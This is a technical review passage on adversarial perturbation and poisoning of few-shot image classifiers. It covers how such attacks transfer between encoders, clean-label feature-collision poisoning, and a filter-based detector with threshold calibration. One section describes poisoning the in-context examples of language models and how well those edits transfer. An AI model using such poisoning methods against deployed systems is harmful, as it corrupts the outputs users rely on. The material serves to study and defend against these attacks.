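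The hot start was meant to help the joint attack find perturbations that transfer better. It spends half the steps perturbing the support images as if they were queries, and the other half on the joint attack. On ImageNet at ε = 0.3, it didn't help, and it made the attack on encoder A with FiLM weaker. Accuracy was 36.4% on encoder B, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary joint attack, and 35.2% on encoder A, compared with 31.5%. The second half of the attack may undo whatever made the first half transfer well. On the surrogate at ε = 0.1, the two versions left accuracy almost the same, at 16.1% and 16.0%.

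Shuffling is meant to keep the attack from overfitting to the support set. The attacker keeps changing which clean images accompany the perturbed ones while computing the perturbations. With half the images perturbed, shuffling made no difference. The second version had more clean images to draw on, but Oldewage and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so they perturbed only 20% of the support set. They report no unshuffled transfer test at 20%, so the poor result could be due to perturbing fewer images and not to shuffling.

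The dropout remedy randomly switches off or blurs the surrogate's FiLM values during the attack, to make the perturbations depend less on them. It increased the relative drop by two or three points, which is within the margin of error. The test was also mild. If the percentages given for the three versions (1%, 2% and 0.5%) are the chances of dropping a value, FiLM was almost always on. Dropout affected only the FiLM values, while the weights that distinguish encoder A from encoder B stayed fixed.

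These experiments support the mismatch explanation but don't rule out overfitting. The remedies also didn't include the methods that work best for query images, such as averaging gradients over altered copies of each image or over several surrogates. The transfer results for support attacks all come from plain PGD, so a better attack might transfer much more successfully.

Neither the joint attack nor the swap attack is reliably better on a new model, so a tester should run both. Oldewage and colleagues conclude that the joint attack never transfers significantly better than the swap attack, but their confidence intervals suggest that this isn't quite right. With relabelling, accuracy is 19.2% ± 1.2 under the joint attack and 21.4% ± 0.9 under the swap attack, and these ranges don't quite overlap. The joint attack is also ahead by 4 points with dropout by layer, and by 1 to 3 points in the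 other CIFAR-100 tests on encoder B with half the images perturbed. But the swap attack is clearly ahead in all four comparisons on ImageNet targets, and in the shuffling test with only 20% of the images perturbed.

### Targets that nobody has reported on

The largest gap in these tests is that every target is Simple CNAPS. Oldewage and colleagues mention similar outcomes for attacks on prototypical networks, CNAPS and MAML, which learns a task by adjusting its weights with a few gradient steps. But they give no figures and don't say whether any of the attacks transferred between kinds of learner. An earlier version of the work, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021), also evaluated the attack on various few-shot algorithms. Success against several learners separately doesn't show that a support set perturbed for one of them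 works on another.

The two encoders are also very similar, since both are ResNet-18s trained on the same data. Transfer to a vision transformer, or to an encoder with different training data, could well be worse. The smallest budget in the transfer tests is ε = 0.1, or at least 12.8 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is slightly above the largest budget that Tan and colleagues used within one model. All the attacks are meant to disrupt every class at once, so there is no evidence on whether an attack on a single class transfers to another encoder.

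These experiments don't cover a common practical case, in which services share a public encoder and differ only in the classifier on top. The attacker could then compute the exact features of each perturbed image, and would lack only the rule that turns those features into classes. Such an attack should transfer better than one between encoders A and B, but its success could still depend on that rule. If half of the kingfisher images are perturbed, a prototypical network averages them with the clean ones and puts the class mean somewhere in between. A linear classifier trained on the same features might learn to recognise both groups as kingfishers and still classify clean photographs correctly.

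A tester can separate these effects by changing one part at a time:

| Surrogate and target share | What differs | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Classifier on top | Dependence on the comparison rule |
| Encoder weights and classifier | FiLM on or off | Dependence on adapting the encoder |
| Architecture, training data and classifier | Random seed used in training | Dependence on one set of trained weights |
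| Classifier only | Architecture and training data | Transfer to an unfamiliar encoder |

Each test should include the joint attack, the swap attack and random noise at the same budget, first with all the support images perturbed and then with half of them. The swap attack replaces the original support images with other photographs, so it needs its own clean baseline using those photographs unperturbed. When the tester has both models, measuring their gradient alignment on support images would show whether a failure comes from misaligned gradients.

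### Perturbed examples in a language model's prompt

A language model can also classify from a few examples. The user writes some labelled texts into the prompt, followed by an unlabelled one, and the model labels it without any change to its weights. Altering the labelled examples is the closest equivalent of a support attack, and researchers have tested it on more target models than they have the image version.

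*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changed up to five words or characters in each example, or added up to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of it, and left the labels alone. A model represents the end of the prompt as a vector at every layer, and these vectors carry much of the model's information about the task. For each example separately, the attack searches for edits that change these vectors as much as possible, measured at the layer that changes least. Like the swap attack, it does not take into account which other examples will be in the prompt.

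They computed edits on the open model Llama2-7B and tried them on seven other models. They also computed edits directly on each of the open models. The figures below are for synonym replacements, averaged over their five text datasets.

| Target | Clean | Edits computed on the target | Edits computed on Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 64.9% | 13.4% | 32.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 66.2% | 13.7% | 29.2% |
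| GPT-J-6B | 64.5% | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 68.1% | 13.1% | 27.9% |
| MPT-7B | 68.3% | 14.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | – | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | – | 75.1% |

On the open models, the transferred edits caused relative drops of 50% to 62%, compared with about 80% for edits computed on the target itself. The drops were only 17% and 12% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more vulnerable, but the smallest model, Pythia-2.8B, had the smallest relative drop of the five open ones. The clear divide is between the open models and the two commercial ones, which differed from Llama2-7B in more than size. All these models are now several generations old.

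Two of the datasets have only two labels, so a model that learned nothing from its examples should still score about 50% if those labels are equally common. On one of them, a set of film reviews, edits computed on Llama2-7B cut that model's own accuracy to 18.5%. An attack that only scrambles the model's internal vectors has no obvious reason to consistently reverse its answers. The models may instead have stopped giving either of the permitted labels, which would count as an error every time. A few-shot image classifier always picks one of its classes, so it can't fail this way.

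Language models also depend less on the labels in the examples. When He and colleagues replaced the labels of the film reviews with random ones, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 82.1%. The same change would reduce a prototypical network's accuracy to chance, because every class mean would average images of all the classes. A language model may already be able to tell a good review from a bad one, and use the examples mainly to determine what kind of answer is expected. This prior ability could also explain why GPT-4 lost so little accuracy.

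Image and language attacks can be compared most fairly when every example is perturbed. Both then transferred well to similar models, with relative drops of 74% on encoder B and 50% to 62% on the open language models. Image attacks transferred poorly when half the support set was clean. The language results don't show whether the same is true of language attacks, because He and colleagues tested partly clean examples only on Llama2-7B.

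Another study bears on what happens when the target learns from its examples in a different way. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do linear regression from 40 examples in the prompt. The attacker alters examples to force a chosen numerical answer. For the simplest of these networks, Anwar and colleagues prove that changing one example is enough. Such a network behaves as if it takes a single step of gradient descent, so with *M* examples its prediction for a query $x_q$ has the form

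$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \, x_i^{\top} \Gamma \, x_q,$$

where Γ is a matrix fixed by training. The prediction is linear in each label $y_i$. If $x_i^{\top}\Gamma x_q$ is 4 for one example, raising its label by 30 raises the prediction by 30 × 4/40 = 3. Ordinary labels in this experiment have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so this would be a glaring outlier, whereas an image attack has to stay within its budget.

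Attacks on this simple network failed on larger GPT-2-type transformers. Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares, the standard formula for linear regression. Both results suggest that using different learning methods can block transfer even when the two learners solve the same task. If the same is true of images, a support set perturbed for Simple CNAPS may have little effect on a learner such as MAML.

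Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers that had the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds. Attacks transferred readily between small models but poorly between large ones, even though the large ones were about equally accurate on ordinary tasks. They conclude that the large models may have learned different methods of regression. Encoders A and B offer a similar comparison for few-shot image classifiers, but they also differ in whether they were trained with FiLM. Training one encoder several times with different seeds would show how much of the loss in transfer comes from the seed alone.

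## What changes when only some support images are perturbed

A perturbed support set did much less damage to an unfamiliar encoder when half of its images were clean, and many attackers will control fewer than half. Someone who posts altered kingfisher photographs online may get only one of them into the birdwatcher's five support images. The damage that image can do depends on how the classifier combines its support images and on whether the attacker wants errors across the whole class or only on one particular photograph.

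### How averaging dilutes a single image

In a 5-shot prototypical network, moving one image's feature vector by a distance *d* moves the class mean by only *d*/5. The budget ε applies to each image separately, so the attacker can't make up for four clean images by perturbing the fifth by more than ε.

Suppose a query image lies at distance *r* from its own class mean and at a larger distance *R* from the nearest other mean. The classifier gets it wrong once its own mean is more than *R* away. The cheapest way to achieve this is to push the mean directly away from the query image. An attacker who moves *m* of the *N* support images by *d* each in that direction needs

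$$r + \frac{m\,d}{N} > R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{N\,(R - r)}{m}.$$

With *r* = 6 and *R* = 10, each image must move just over 4 units if all five are perturbed, but if only one is perturbed, it must move just over 20.

Ruining the whole class takes a larger shift of the mean, because the same shift has to work for photographs that lie in many directions from it. If the photographs scatter evenly in a space with hundreds of dimensions, any shift is nearly at right angles to the directions of most of them. A shift of length *s* then works if, roughly, $r^2 + s^2 > R^2$. With the same distances, the mean must move 8 units instead of 4, so a single image must move 40.

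In a two-dimensional example, the kingfisher mean is at (0, 0) and the heron mean is at (10, 0), so the border between them is the vertical line x = 5. The attacker can move any of the five kingfisher support images 30 units to the left. Moving one image puts the kingfisher mean at (−6, 0) and the border at x = 2. Moving all five puts the mean at (−30, 0) and the border at x = −10.

| Kingfisher photograph | Answer with one image moved | Answer with five moved | Distance one image would have to move |
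|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | heron | heron | 20 |
| (1, 2) | kingfisher | heron | 40 |
| (−2, 0) | kingfisher | heron | 70 |

The direction in which an image's features move matters as well as the distance. If a real heron photograph were mistakenly included in the kingfisher examples, it would pull the kingfisher mean 2 units towards the herons and move the border from 5 to 6. The classifier would then misclassify some herons, but no kingfishers. To make it miss kingfishers by perturbing one image, the attacker has to move that image's features well outside the range of ordinary photographs. Whether a perturbation can do this within its budget depends on the encoder, and a tester with access to the encoder can measure it.

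### Classifiers that do more than average

CAN compares images by cosine distance, so only the direction of the class's features matters. If the four clean feature vectors all point the same way and the perturbed one is the same length as each of them, the perturbed vector can turn their average by at most about 14 degrees. It must be longer to turn the average further. A perturbed vector four times as long as each clean one, and at right angles to them, would turn the average by 45 degrees.

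CAN's attention step could either weaken or strengthen the effect of perturbing only some support images. It gives more weight to regions where the class matches the query image, which might reduce the influence of regions that a perturbed image has corrupted. But an attacker who knows the model's parameters can design the perturbation so that the corrupted regions get the extra weight.

RelationNet sums the feature maps of five support images, only one of which is perturbed here. The network that then scores the similarity isn't linear, so a fifth of the shift may have much more or much less than a fifth of the effect. The *d*/5 rule is also a poor guide for Simple CNAPS, where one image can change the features of all the others.

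### The one-image experiment

Tan and colleagues compared perturbing one support image with perturbing all five on CAN, using their strongest settings (ε = 12 for PGD). They did this in both transfer tests, one with fixed support images and one with new ones. Attack success was clearly lower with one image, and they concluded that attacking a single image is not worthwhile. They show the rates only as bars, without printed values, and the bars include the errors that CAN makes without any attack, about 22% of images from the attacked classes on miniImageNet and 12% on CUB.

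The size of the loss is a little surprising. If the shift in features were proportional to ε, one image at ε = 12 would move a class mean almost as far as five images at ε = 3 (a fifth of the full shift, compared with a quarter). Yet perturbing five images at ε = 3 had worked about as well as perturbing five at ε = 12 when the support images stayed fixed. Perhaps the first few units of ε produce most of the shift, so cutting ε to a quarter reduces the shift by much less than three quarters. CAN's attention may also protect it when most of the images are clean.

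Tan and colleagues expected RelationNet to behave like CAN but didn't test it, and their measurements give some reason to doubt that it would. With four perturbed images as the support set and a fifth as the query, RelationNet put the fifth in the attacked class 74% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset and the attack, compared with 99% to 100% for CAN. RelationNet's perturbed images may therefore act less uniformly than CAN's. Tan and colleagues also didn't test the prototypical network, the only classifier for which we can make a definite prediction from the arithmetic above.

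### Two, three or four images

Tan and colleagues did not test attacks on two, three or four images, but they say the results would interpolate between those for one and five. The shift of a class mean grows linearly with the number of perturbed images if they all move the same way, but the attack's success rate generally does not grow linearly.

Suppose the class mean in a 5-shot prototypical network must move 10 units on average before the network misclassifies a kingfisher photograph, with a standard deviation of 3 units between photographs. The table shows the share of photographs misclassified when each perturbed image's features move by one of three distances.

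| Distance each image moves | 1 perturbed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 1% | 4% | 18% | 45% | 75% |
| 20 units | 2% | 25% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 40 units | 25% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, linear interpolation between 25% for one image and 100% for five gives 44% for two, but the attack reaches 98%. In the first row, the same method gives 38% for three images, but the attack reaches only 18%. So a defender can't tell from the results for one and five images whether perturbing two is nearly harmless or nearly as bad as perturbing five. An attacker who supplies two of the five images is also more plausible than one who supplies them all.

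A tester could fill the gap with a modest experiment that perturbs one to five images in the same support sets. Each number would need a new attack, because an image optimised to work alongside four others may not be the best one to use alone. Recording how far the class mean moves would show whether averaging accounts for the result.

### When the attacker wants one photograph misread

All of this assumes that the attacker wants the classifier to miss kingfishers in general. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can alter at most *T* support images, and distinguishes between trying to change the answer for one test image and trying to spoil as many answers as possible over a whole set. An attacker targeting one image can choose the direction of the shift to suit that image, regardless of what happens to the other answers. Leaving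 those unchanged even helps the attacker, because the user has less reason to suspect anything.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known attack of this kind, feature collision. The attacker picks a query image *q* and a base image $x_b$ from the class they want the classifier to choose. They then look for an image that resembles the base image to a person but has the features of *q*:

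$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(q) \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_b \rVert_2^2.$$

The constant β controls how closely the result resembles the base image $x_b$. Each round of the search takes a gradient step that brings the image's features closer to those of *q*, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards $x_b$.

Shafahi and colleagues used a pretrained InceptionV3 encoder with fixed weights and trained only a final layer to tell dogs from fish, on 900 photographs of each. They added one altered image to this training set and repeated the test 1,099 times, each time with a different query image. The classifier mislabelled the query image every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change to any pixel value to 2 out of 255, below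 the smallest limit that Tan and colleagues tried.

One altered image among 1,801 could change how the query image was classified because the final layer fits individual examples instead of averaging them. With 2,048 weights, it could fit all the examples, including the altered one. To put that image on its labelled side, training rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. The query image had nearly the same features, so it ended up on that side too. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% attack success is not generally possible.

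A linear classifier trained on 25 support images has far fewer examples to fit, so it should be at least as vulnerable, unless strong regularisation keeps it from fitting each image closely.

A prototypical network compares a photograph with the mean of each class's support images, so the effect of perturbing one image depends on how many the class has. Suppose each class has five, and the attacker wants a heron photograph classified as a kingfisher. The photograph lies 5 units from the heron mean and 10 from the kingfisher mean. If the attacker gives a kingfisher support image near its class mean exactly the photograph's features, the kingfisher mean moves a fifth of the way towards the photograph. It is then 8 units away, still farther than the heron mean. A second such image brings it to 6 units and a third to 4, so the attack needs three of the five. To succeed with only one, the attacker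 would have to move that image more than 25 units in the photograph's direction, past the photograph. In a 1-shot task, giving the one support image exactly the photograph's features always works, because that image is the class mean.

Wang and colleagues adapted feature collision to support sets when they tested FCert, their defence, on CLIP and DINOv2 features. They report that prototypical networks and linear classifiers could withstand only a small number of poisoned images. But their tests favour the attacker. They set the penalty on visible change to zero, and in the stronger version they altered *T* images in every class, so *T* = 1 in a 5-way task means five altered images. For linear classifiers, that version also replaced images of the query's true class with images of another class but kept the original label, a change a person could spot.

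They also computed a new poisoned support set for each query image, so if accuracy fell to 40%, that wouldn't mean that any one support set would cause 60% of queries to fail. Someone assessing a service against single-query attacks should report the share of the attacker's chosen images that the classifier misclassifies, and separately its accuracy on all other images.

### Whether one image still works on another encoder

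A collision matches the altered image to the chosen one in a single encoder's feature space. A second encoder may still place the altered image among the kingfishers, far from the chosen heron, in which case it has no effect. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) identified this as the main obstacle, describing feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the model. Its remedy, Convex Polytope, uses several surrogate encoders to arrange several altered images so that they surround the chosen image in feature space. If a linear classifier gives all of them the same label, it must also give that label to every point between them. The chosen image therefore only has to lie somewhere inside the group, which is easier to achieve on an unfamiliar encoder than an exact match.

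*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the Convex Polytope attack succeeded half the time against unknown models with 1% of the training data poisoned. That percentage doesn't carry over to few-shot tasks, because 1% of a 25-image support set is a quarter of an image. An attack that needs a group of images might have to perturb all five examples of a class.

A later variant, Bullseye Polytope, places the chosen image near the centre of the group. *SAGE*, an October 2026 study of how to clean poisoned training data, describes this variant as transferring more reliably than feature collision. Bullseye Polytope should suit prototypical networks particularly well, because if the features of all five support images of a class are centred on those of the chosen image, the class mean matches them. But this again requires the attacker to control the whole class.

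Recent work mostly assumes that the attacker knows the encoder. *SAGE* makes this assumption about the pretrained encoder for both of its attacks, and uses 500 altered images on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny ImageNet. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) uses feature collision to corrupt the reward models that guide image generators, and computes the collisions on the same frozen encoder that it attacks. This is realistic for services built on CLIP, but it doesn't test whether the attacks transfer to other encoders. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the test setup, so success in these settings is weak evidence that the attacks would work on a support set of 25 images with an unknown encoder.

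Even an attack built on the right encoder may fail if the user retrains that encoder. When Shafahi and colleagues let all layers of a smaller network learn, a single altered image failed. The early layers adjusted until the image's features returned to those of its labelled class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. The attack needed about 50 altered images, each with a faint overlay of the chosen photograph, to reach success rates of up to 60%. A few-shot learner that adjusts its whole encoder to the support set might escape a one-image collision in the same way. But with only 25 images to learn from, it may memorise the altered one instead.

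## Building a detector for perturbed support sets

A defender can check a support set before using it, but the perturbations may not be noticeable from the images and their labels. Tan and colleagues proposed a detector that filters the support images and measures how much the classifier's scores change. The detector needs no examples of attacks, and with the best filter it separated perturbed support sets from clean ones almost perfectly. But the attackers in their tests didn't know about the detector, and detectors for ordinary classifiers have often failed against attackers who knew about them.

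### Why agreement between the images gives little away

A detector can hold out one of a class's five images and check whether the classifier still recognises it from the other four. Perturbed images pass this check more often than clean ones, because Tan and colleagues' attack usually moves all five together. On miniImageNet, CAN recognised 78.3% of clean held-out images and 100% of perturbed ones.

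Perfect agreement is evidence that a support set has been perturbed, but it is too weak to be useful. A defender who flagged every set whose held-out image CAN recognised would catch all the perturbed sets, but would also flag 78% of the clean ones. If the defender held out each of the five images in turn and flagged only sets where CAN recognised all five, they would still flag about 30% of clean sets, assuming the errors are independent.

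### The algorithm

The detector checks one class at a time.

1. Hold out one of the class's N support images at random.
2. Build the classifier from the remaining images of that class and the support images of the other classes. Record its raw scores for the held-out image.
3. Filter the remaining images of the class being checked, leave the held-out image as it is, and record the scores again.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores.
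5. Flag the class's support images if the total exceeds a threshold.

If *b* is the held-out image, *A* the remaining images and *r* the filter, the detection score is

$$U = \lVert h(r(A),\, b) - h(A,\, b) \rVert_1.$$

The method needs at least two images per class, so it can't check a 1-shot task.

This example uses invented scores for a prototypical network, whose raw scores are negative squared distances. The detector is checking the birdwatcher's kingfisher images.

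| Support images | Kingfisher | Heron | Puffin | Wren | Magpie | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before filtering | −20 | −45 | −60 | −50 | −55 | |
| Clean, after filtering | −23 | −45 | −60 | −50 | −55 | 3 |
| Perturbed, before filtering | −2 | −95 | −120 | −105 | −110 | |
| Perturbed, after filtering | −38 | −95 | −120 | −105 | −110 | 36 |

With a threshold of 10, the detector flags only the perturbed set. Only the kingfisher score changes, because a prototypical network computes each class's score from that class's mean alone. RelationNet and CAN also compare the held-out image with one class at a time, but in Simple CNAPS, filtering the kingfisher images could change all five scores.

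For a prototypical network, we can work out what U measures. Let *m* be the mean feature vector of the remaining images, and *e* the distance and direction by which the filter moves it. Then

$$U = \big|\, \lVert e \rVert^2 - 2\, e \cdot (f(b) - m) \,\big|.$$

Perturbed images have nearly identical features, so $f(b) - m$ is close to zero and U is roughly the squared distance that the filter moves the mean. A filter works well if it barely changes the features of clean images but undoes much of the perturbation. The held-out image keeps its perturbation, so it ends up far from the filtered images it used to match.

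### Setting the threshold on clean images

Tan and colleagues didn't choose a threshold, but a defender has to. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a rule that uses only clean data. The defender computes the detection score of *n* clean examples, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where α is the false alarm rate the defender will accept. With 199 clean support sets and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th score. A false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 clean sets, because with fewer the formula asks for a score beyond the end of the list.

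False alarms add up across the classes in a task. If the detector flags 5% of clean classes and these errors are independent, a clean 5-way task has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per class, the chance is about 5%.

The rule also depends on later clean examples resembling those used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues built a detector for ordinary classifiers and calibrated it on 5,000 clean images for a false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate on another 5,000 was 5.58%. When they switched to a very different kind of image, the old threshold could flag too many clean images. Recalibrating on clean images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

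Few-shot classifiers meet new classes in every task, so a defender should calibrate the detection threshold on classes that neither the encoder nor the filter learned from. The number of classes matters as well as the number of support sets, as it does for attack success rates, and miniImageNet has only 16 validation classes. Tan and colleagues also used the validation images to choose their autoencoder's weights, so anyone copying their procedure needs other classes to set the threshold.

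### Comparing the filters

Tan and colleagues tried five filters.

- The feature-preserving autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it.
- The median filter slides a 2 × 2 window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.
- Total variation minimisation selects pixels at random and reconstructs the image while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.
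- Bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, here from 256 to 64.
- The noise filter adds normally distributed random noise.

The autoencoder was the only filter that they had to train. They first trained a standard autoencoder to reproduce the pixels of clean images, but it detected attacks poorly because it didn't preserve the features that the few-shot classifier uses. They then fine-tuned it to minimise

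$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left( 0.01\,\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat x_i \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\dim(x_i)}} + \frac{\lVert f_i - \hat f_i \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\dim(f_i)}} \right),$$

where $x_i$ is one of *M* clean images, $\hat x_i$ its reconstruction, and $f_i$ and $\hat f_i$ their features from the classifier's encoder. The second term teaches the autoencoder to leave the features of clean images alone. It never sees a perturbed image in training, so it has no reason to preserve the features that a perturbation creates. It also worked on new classes, as a filter for few-shot tasks must.

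The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random perturbed support set higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In each cell, the first figure is for PGD with ε = 12 and the second is for the strongest Carlini-Wagner variant. All five images of the attacked class are perturbed, and the detector uses one random split.

| Classifier and dataset | Autoencoder | Median | Total variation | Noise | Bit reduction |
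|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.998 / 0.936 | 0.813 / 0.520 | 0.765 / 0.455 | 0.415 / 0.297 |
| RelationNet, CUB | 0.997 / 0.974 | 0.983 / 0.899 | 0.756 / 0.559 | 0.779 / 0.605 | 0.518 / 0.444 |
| CAN, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.995 / 0.963 | 0.938 / 0.983 | 0.657 / 0.007 | 0.938 / 0.999 |
| CAN, CUB | 0.999 / 0.988 | 0.985 / 0.986 | 0.968 / 0.948 | 0.868 / 0.024 | 0.939 / 0.972 |
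| Prototypical network, miniImageNet | 0.999 / 0.973 | 0.998 / 0.945 | 0.999 / 0.960 | 0.998 / 0.902 | 0.357 / 0.422 |
| Prototypical network, CUB | 0.999 / 0.942 | 0.997 / 0.929 | 0.999 / 0.928 | 0.997 / 0.885 | 0.057 / 0.261 |

The autoencoder is best or joint best in every case, with AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.999 on PGD and 0.942 to 0.999 on the Carlini-Wagner variant. The median filter is a sensible first choice for a defender because it needs no training and its AUROC is never more than 0.075 lower. Total variation does nearly as well on the prototypical network but performs close to chance on RelationNet under the Carlini-Wagner variant.

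Training the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's final scores as well as its features didn't help. On RelationNet, AUROC stayed the same against PGD but fell against the Carlini-Wagner variant, from 0.979 to 0.950 on miniImageNet and from 0.974 to 0.971 on CUB.

Tan and colleagues also tested two general methods for finding unusual inputs. ODIN shifts an image slightly towards the class that the classifier ranks highest, makes the output probabilities more even, and flags the image if the highest probability is still low. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of random features, and flags examples that end up alone after few splits. Both methods did well in some settings and failed in others, but Tan and colleagues plotted the AUROCs without giving the values. The isolation forest was unreliable even though they had tuned its number of trees on a mixture of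 clean and attacked data, an advantage that the filters didn't have.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches most attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean inputs trigger a false alarm. Tan and colleagues give only AUROCs. If the scores of clean and perturbed sets followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.999 would mean catching 98% of attacks at that false alarm rate, while the autoencoder's lowest AUROC, 0.942, would mean catching only 46%.

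### When the detector is worse than chance

An AUROC far below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups in the wrong direction. When the noise filter is tested on miniImageNet with CAN as the classifier and the Carlini-Wagner variant as the attack, the AUROC is 0.007, so noise changed the scores of nearly all clean sets more than those of perturbed ones. Perhaps the perturbations, which Tan and colleagues didn't clip to a fixed budget, moved the features so far from any other class that a little noise made no difference. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would raise the AUROC to 0.993.

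It is hard to know whether the rule should flag high or low scores. With the noise filter on CAN, high scores indicate PGD and low scores indicate the Carlini-Wagner variant. Bit reduction has AUROCs above 0.93 on CAN but only 0.057 on the prototypical network with CUB under PGD. Tan and colleagues say they reversed the rule for bit reduction on all the classifiers, but no single direction suits both cases. A defender would need examples of attacks to choose the direction, so the method would no longer work without them.

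The detector could also flag scores that are either unusually low or unusually high for clean support sets. The defender can set both limits on clean data, though keeping the same false alarm rate requires a slightly higher upper limit. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, but their AUROCs near zero suggest that it could make some of the weaker filters useful.

### Why counting wrong labels works worse

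Tan and colleagues also tried a simpler score. They held out each of the five images in turn, filtered the other four, and counted how often the classifier put the held-out image in the wrong class:

$$U' = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{predicted class of } b_i \text{ after filtering} \neq c\big],$$

where $b_i$ is the *i*-th held-out image and *c* is the class being checked. With the autoencoder on RelationNet under PGD, this reduced the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.451 on miniImageNet and from 0.997 to 0.326 on CUB. It did well on CAN under PGD, at 0.991 and 0.998, but on the prototypical network under the Carlini-Wagner variant it scored only 0.558 on miniImageNet.

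One reason is that a label changes only if the filter moves the mean far enough for another class to score highest. In the invented example above, filtering lowers the kingfisher score of the perturbed set from −2 to −38, but the heron score is still much lower, at −95. The held-out image keeps its label, so U′ misses a change that U detects easily.

The other reason is that U′ counts every wrong label after filtering, including those that were already wrong. On CUB, RelationNet mislabelled 17% of clean held-out images before filtering, but only 5% of PGD-perturbed ones. The clean sets therefore look more suspicious unless the filter disrupts the perturbed images enough to reverse this difference. Counting only the labels that filtering changes would exclude these earlier errors.

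With the median filter on the prototypical network, U′ has oddly low AUROCs, between 0.000 and 0.004. On CUB, the network recognised 84.3% of clean held-out images. If filtering left that accuracy unchanged, at least a fifth of clean sets would have no errors and could at worst tie with the perturbed sets. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC would be at least 0.1. Either the median filter considerably reduced accuracy on clean images, or Tan and colleagues computed these AUROCs in a way the paper doesn't describe.

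Score changes aren't always better. With total variation on RelationNet, U′ beats U on both datasets and under both attacks. On miniImageNet under the Carlini-Wagner variant, for example, U′ reaches 0.764 and U reaches 0.520. A tester who tries a new filter should compute both.

### Weaker attacks and a single perturbed image

Detection with the autoencoder stayed good at all three attack strengths, including PGD with ε = 3. The autoencoder also beat the median filter at every strength on RelationNet and CAN. The exact size of any decline is unclear because Tan and colleagues printed AUROCs only for the strongest settings and plotted the rest.

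The formula for a prototypical network suggests that detection should eventually weaken quickly as the perturbation budget shrinks. U is roughly the square of the distance the filter moves the class mean, so halving that distance divides U by four. At a small enough budget, the score will fall among those of clean sets. Testing ε = 1 and 2 would show whether this happens before the attack stops working.

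Perturbing only one of the five images also made detection harder. Tan and colleagues tested this on CAN with the autoencoder and the strongest attacks. They call the fall in AUROC slight and say the detector still worked to a reasonable extent, but they again plotted the AUROCs without giving the numerical values.

In one split out of five, the perturbed image is the one held out, so the filter is applied only to clean images. A detector that was perfect in the other four splits and no better than guessing in this one would have an AUROC of 0.9.

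Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose that, in a prototypical network, a filter moves every perturbed image a distance *D* back to its original position. If all five images are perturbed, the filter moves the mean of the remaining four by *D*, and U is about *D*². If only one image is perturbed and it is among those four, the mean moves by *D*/4 and U is about *D*²/16. CAN compares images differently, so the exact ratio won't apply to it, but the three clean images should still dilute the change.

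Tan and colleagues suggest averaging U over several random splits. With five images, a defender can use all five splits, so that the perturbed image is filtered in four of them. This removes the risk of relying only on the split that leaves it unfiltered, and evens out some of the random variation between clean sets. It takes little computation on a prototypical network, because the encoder has to process only the five original images and their five filtered versions. But averaging doesn't undo the dilution, and Tan and colleagues report no results for it with one perturbed image.

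Based on the formula, another approach would be to measure how far the filter moves each image's features and use the largest of the five distances. This would keep the full signal from a single perturbed image. But the largest distance also tends to be higher for clean sets, so the threshold would have to rise, and only a test could show whether the change is worthwhile.

### Other models and newer encoders

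All the perturbations in these tests came from white-box attacks, so the detector always used the same encoder as the attacker. A perturbation computed on a surrogate may move the target's features less, or in different directions for different images. The filter would then have less to undo, and the detector could miss perturbed sets that still do some damage.

Changing the encoder affects the detector too. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that a detector that relies on a network's internal features is tied to that network, because another network's features can differ in number and distribution. The loss for Tan and colleagues' autoencoder includes the encoder's features, so the defender has to retrain the autoencoder for every new encoder. With the median filter, the defender only has to set a new threshold.

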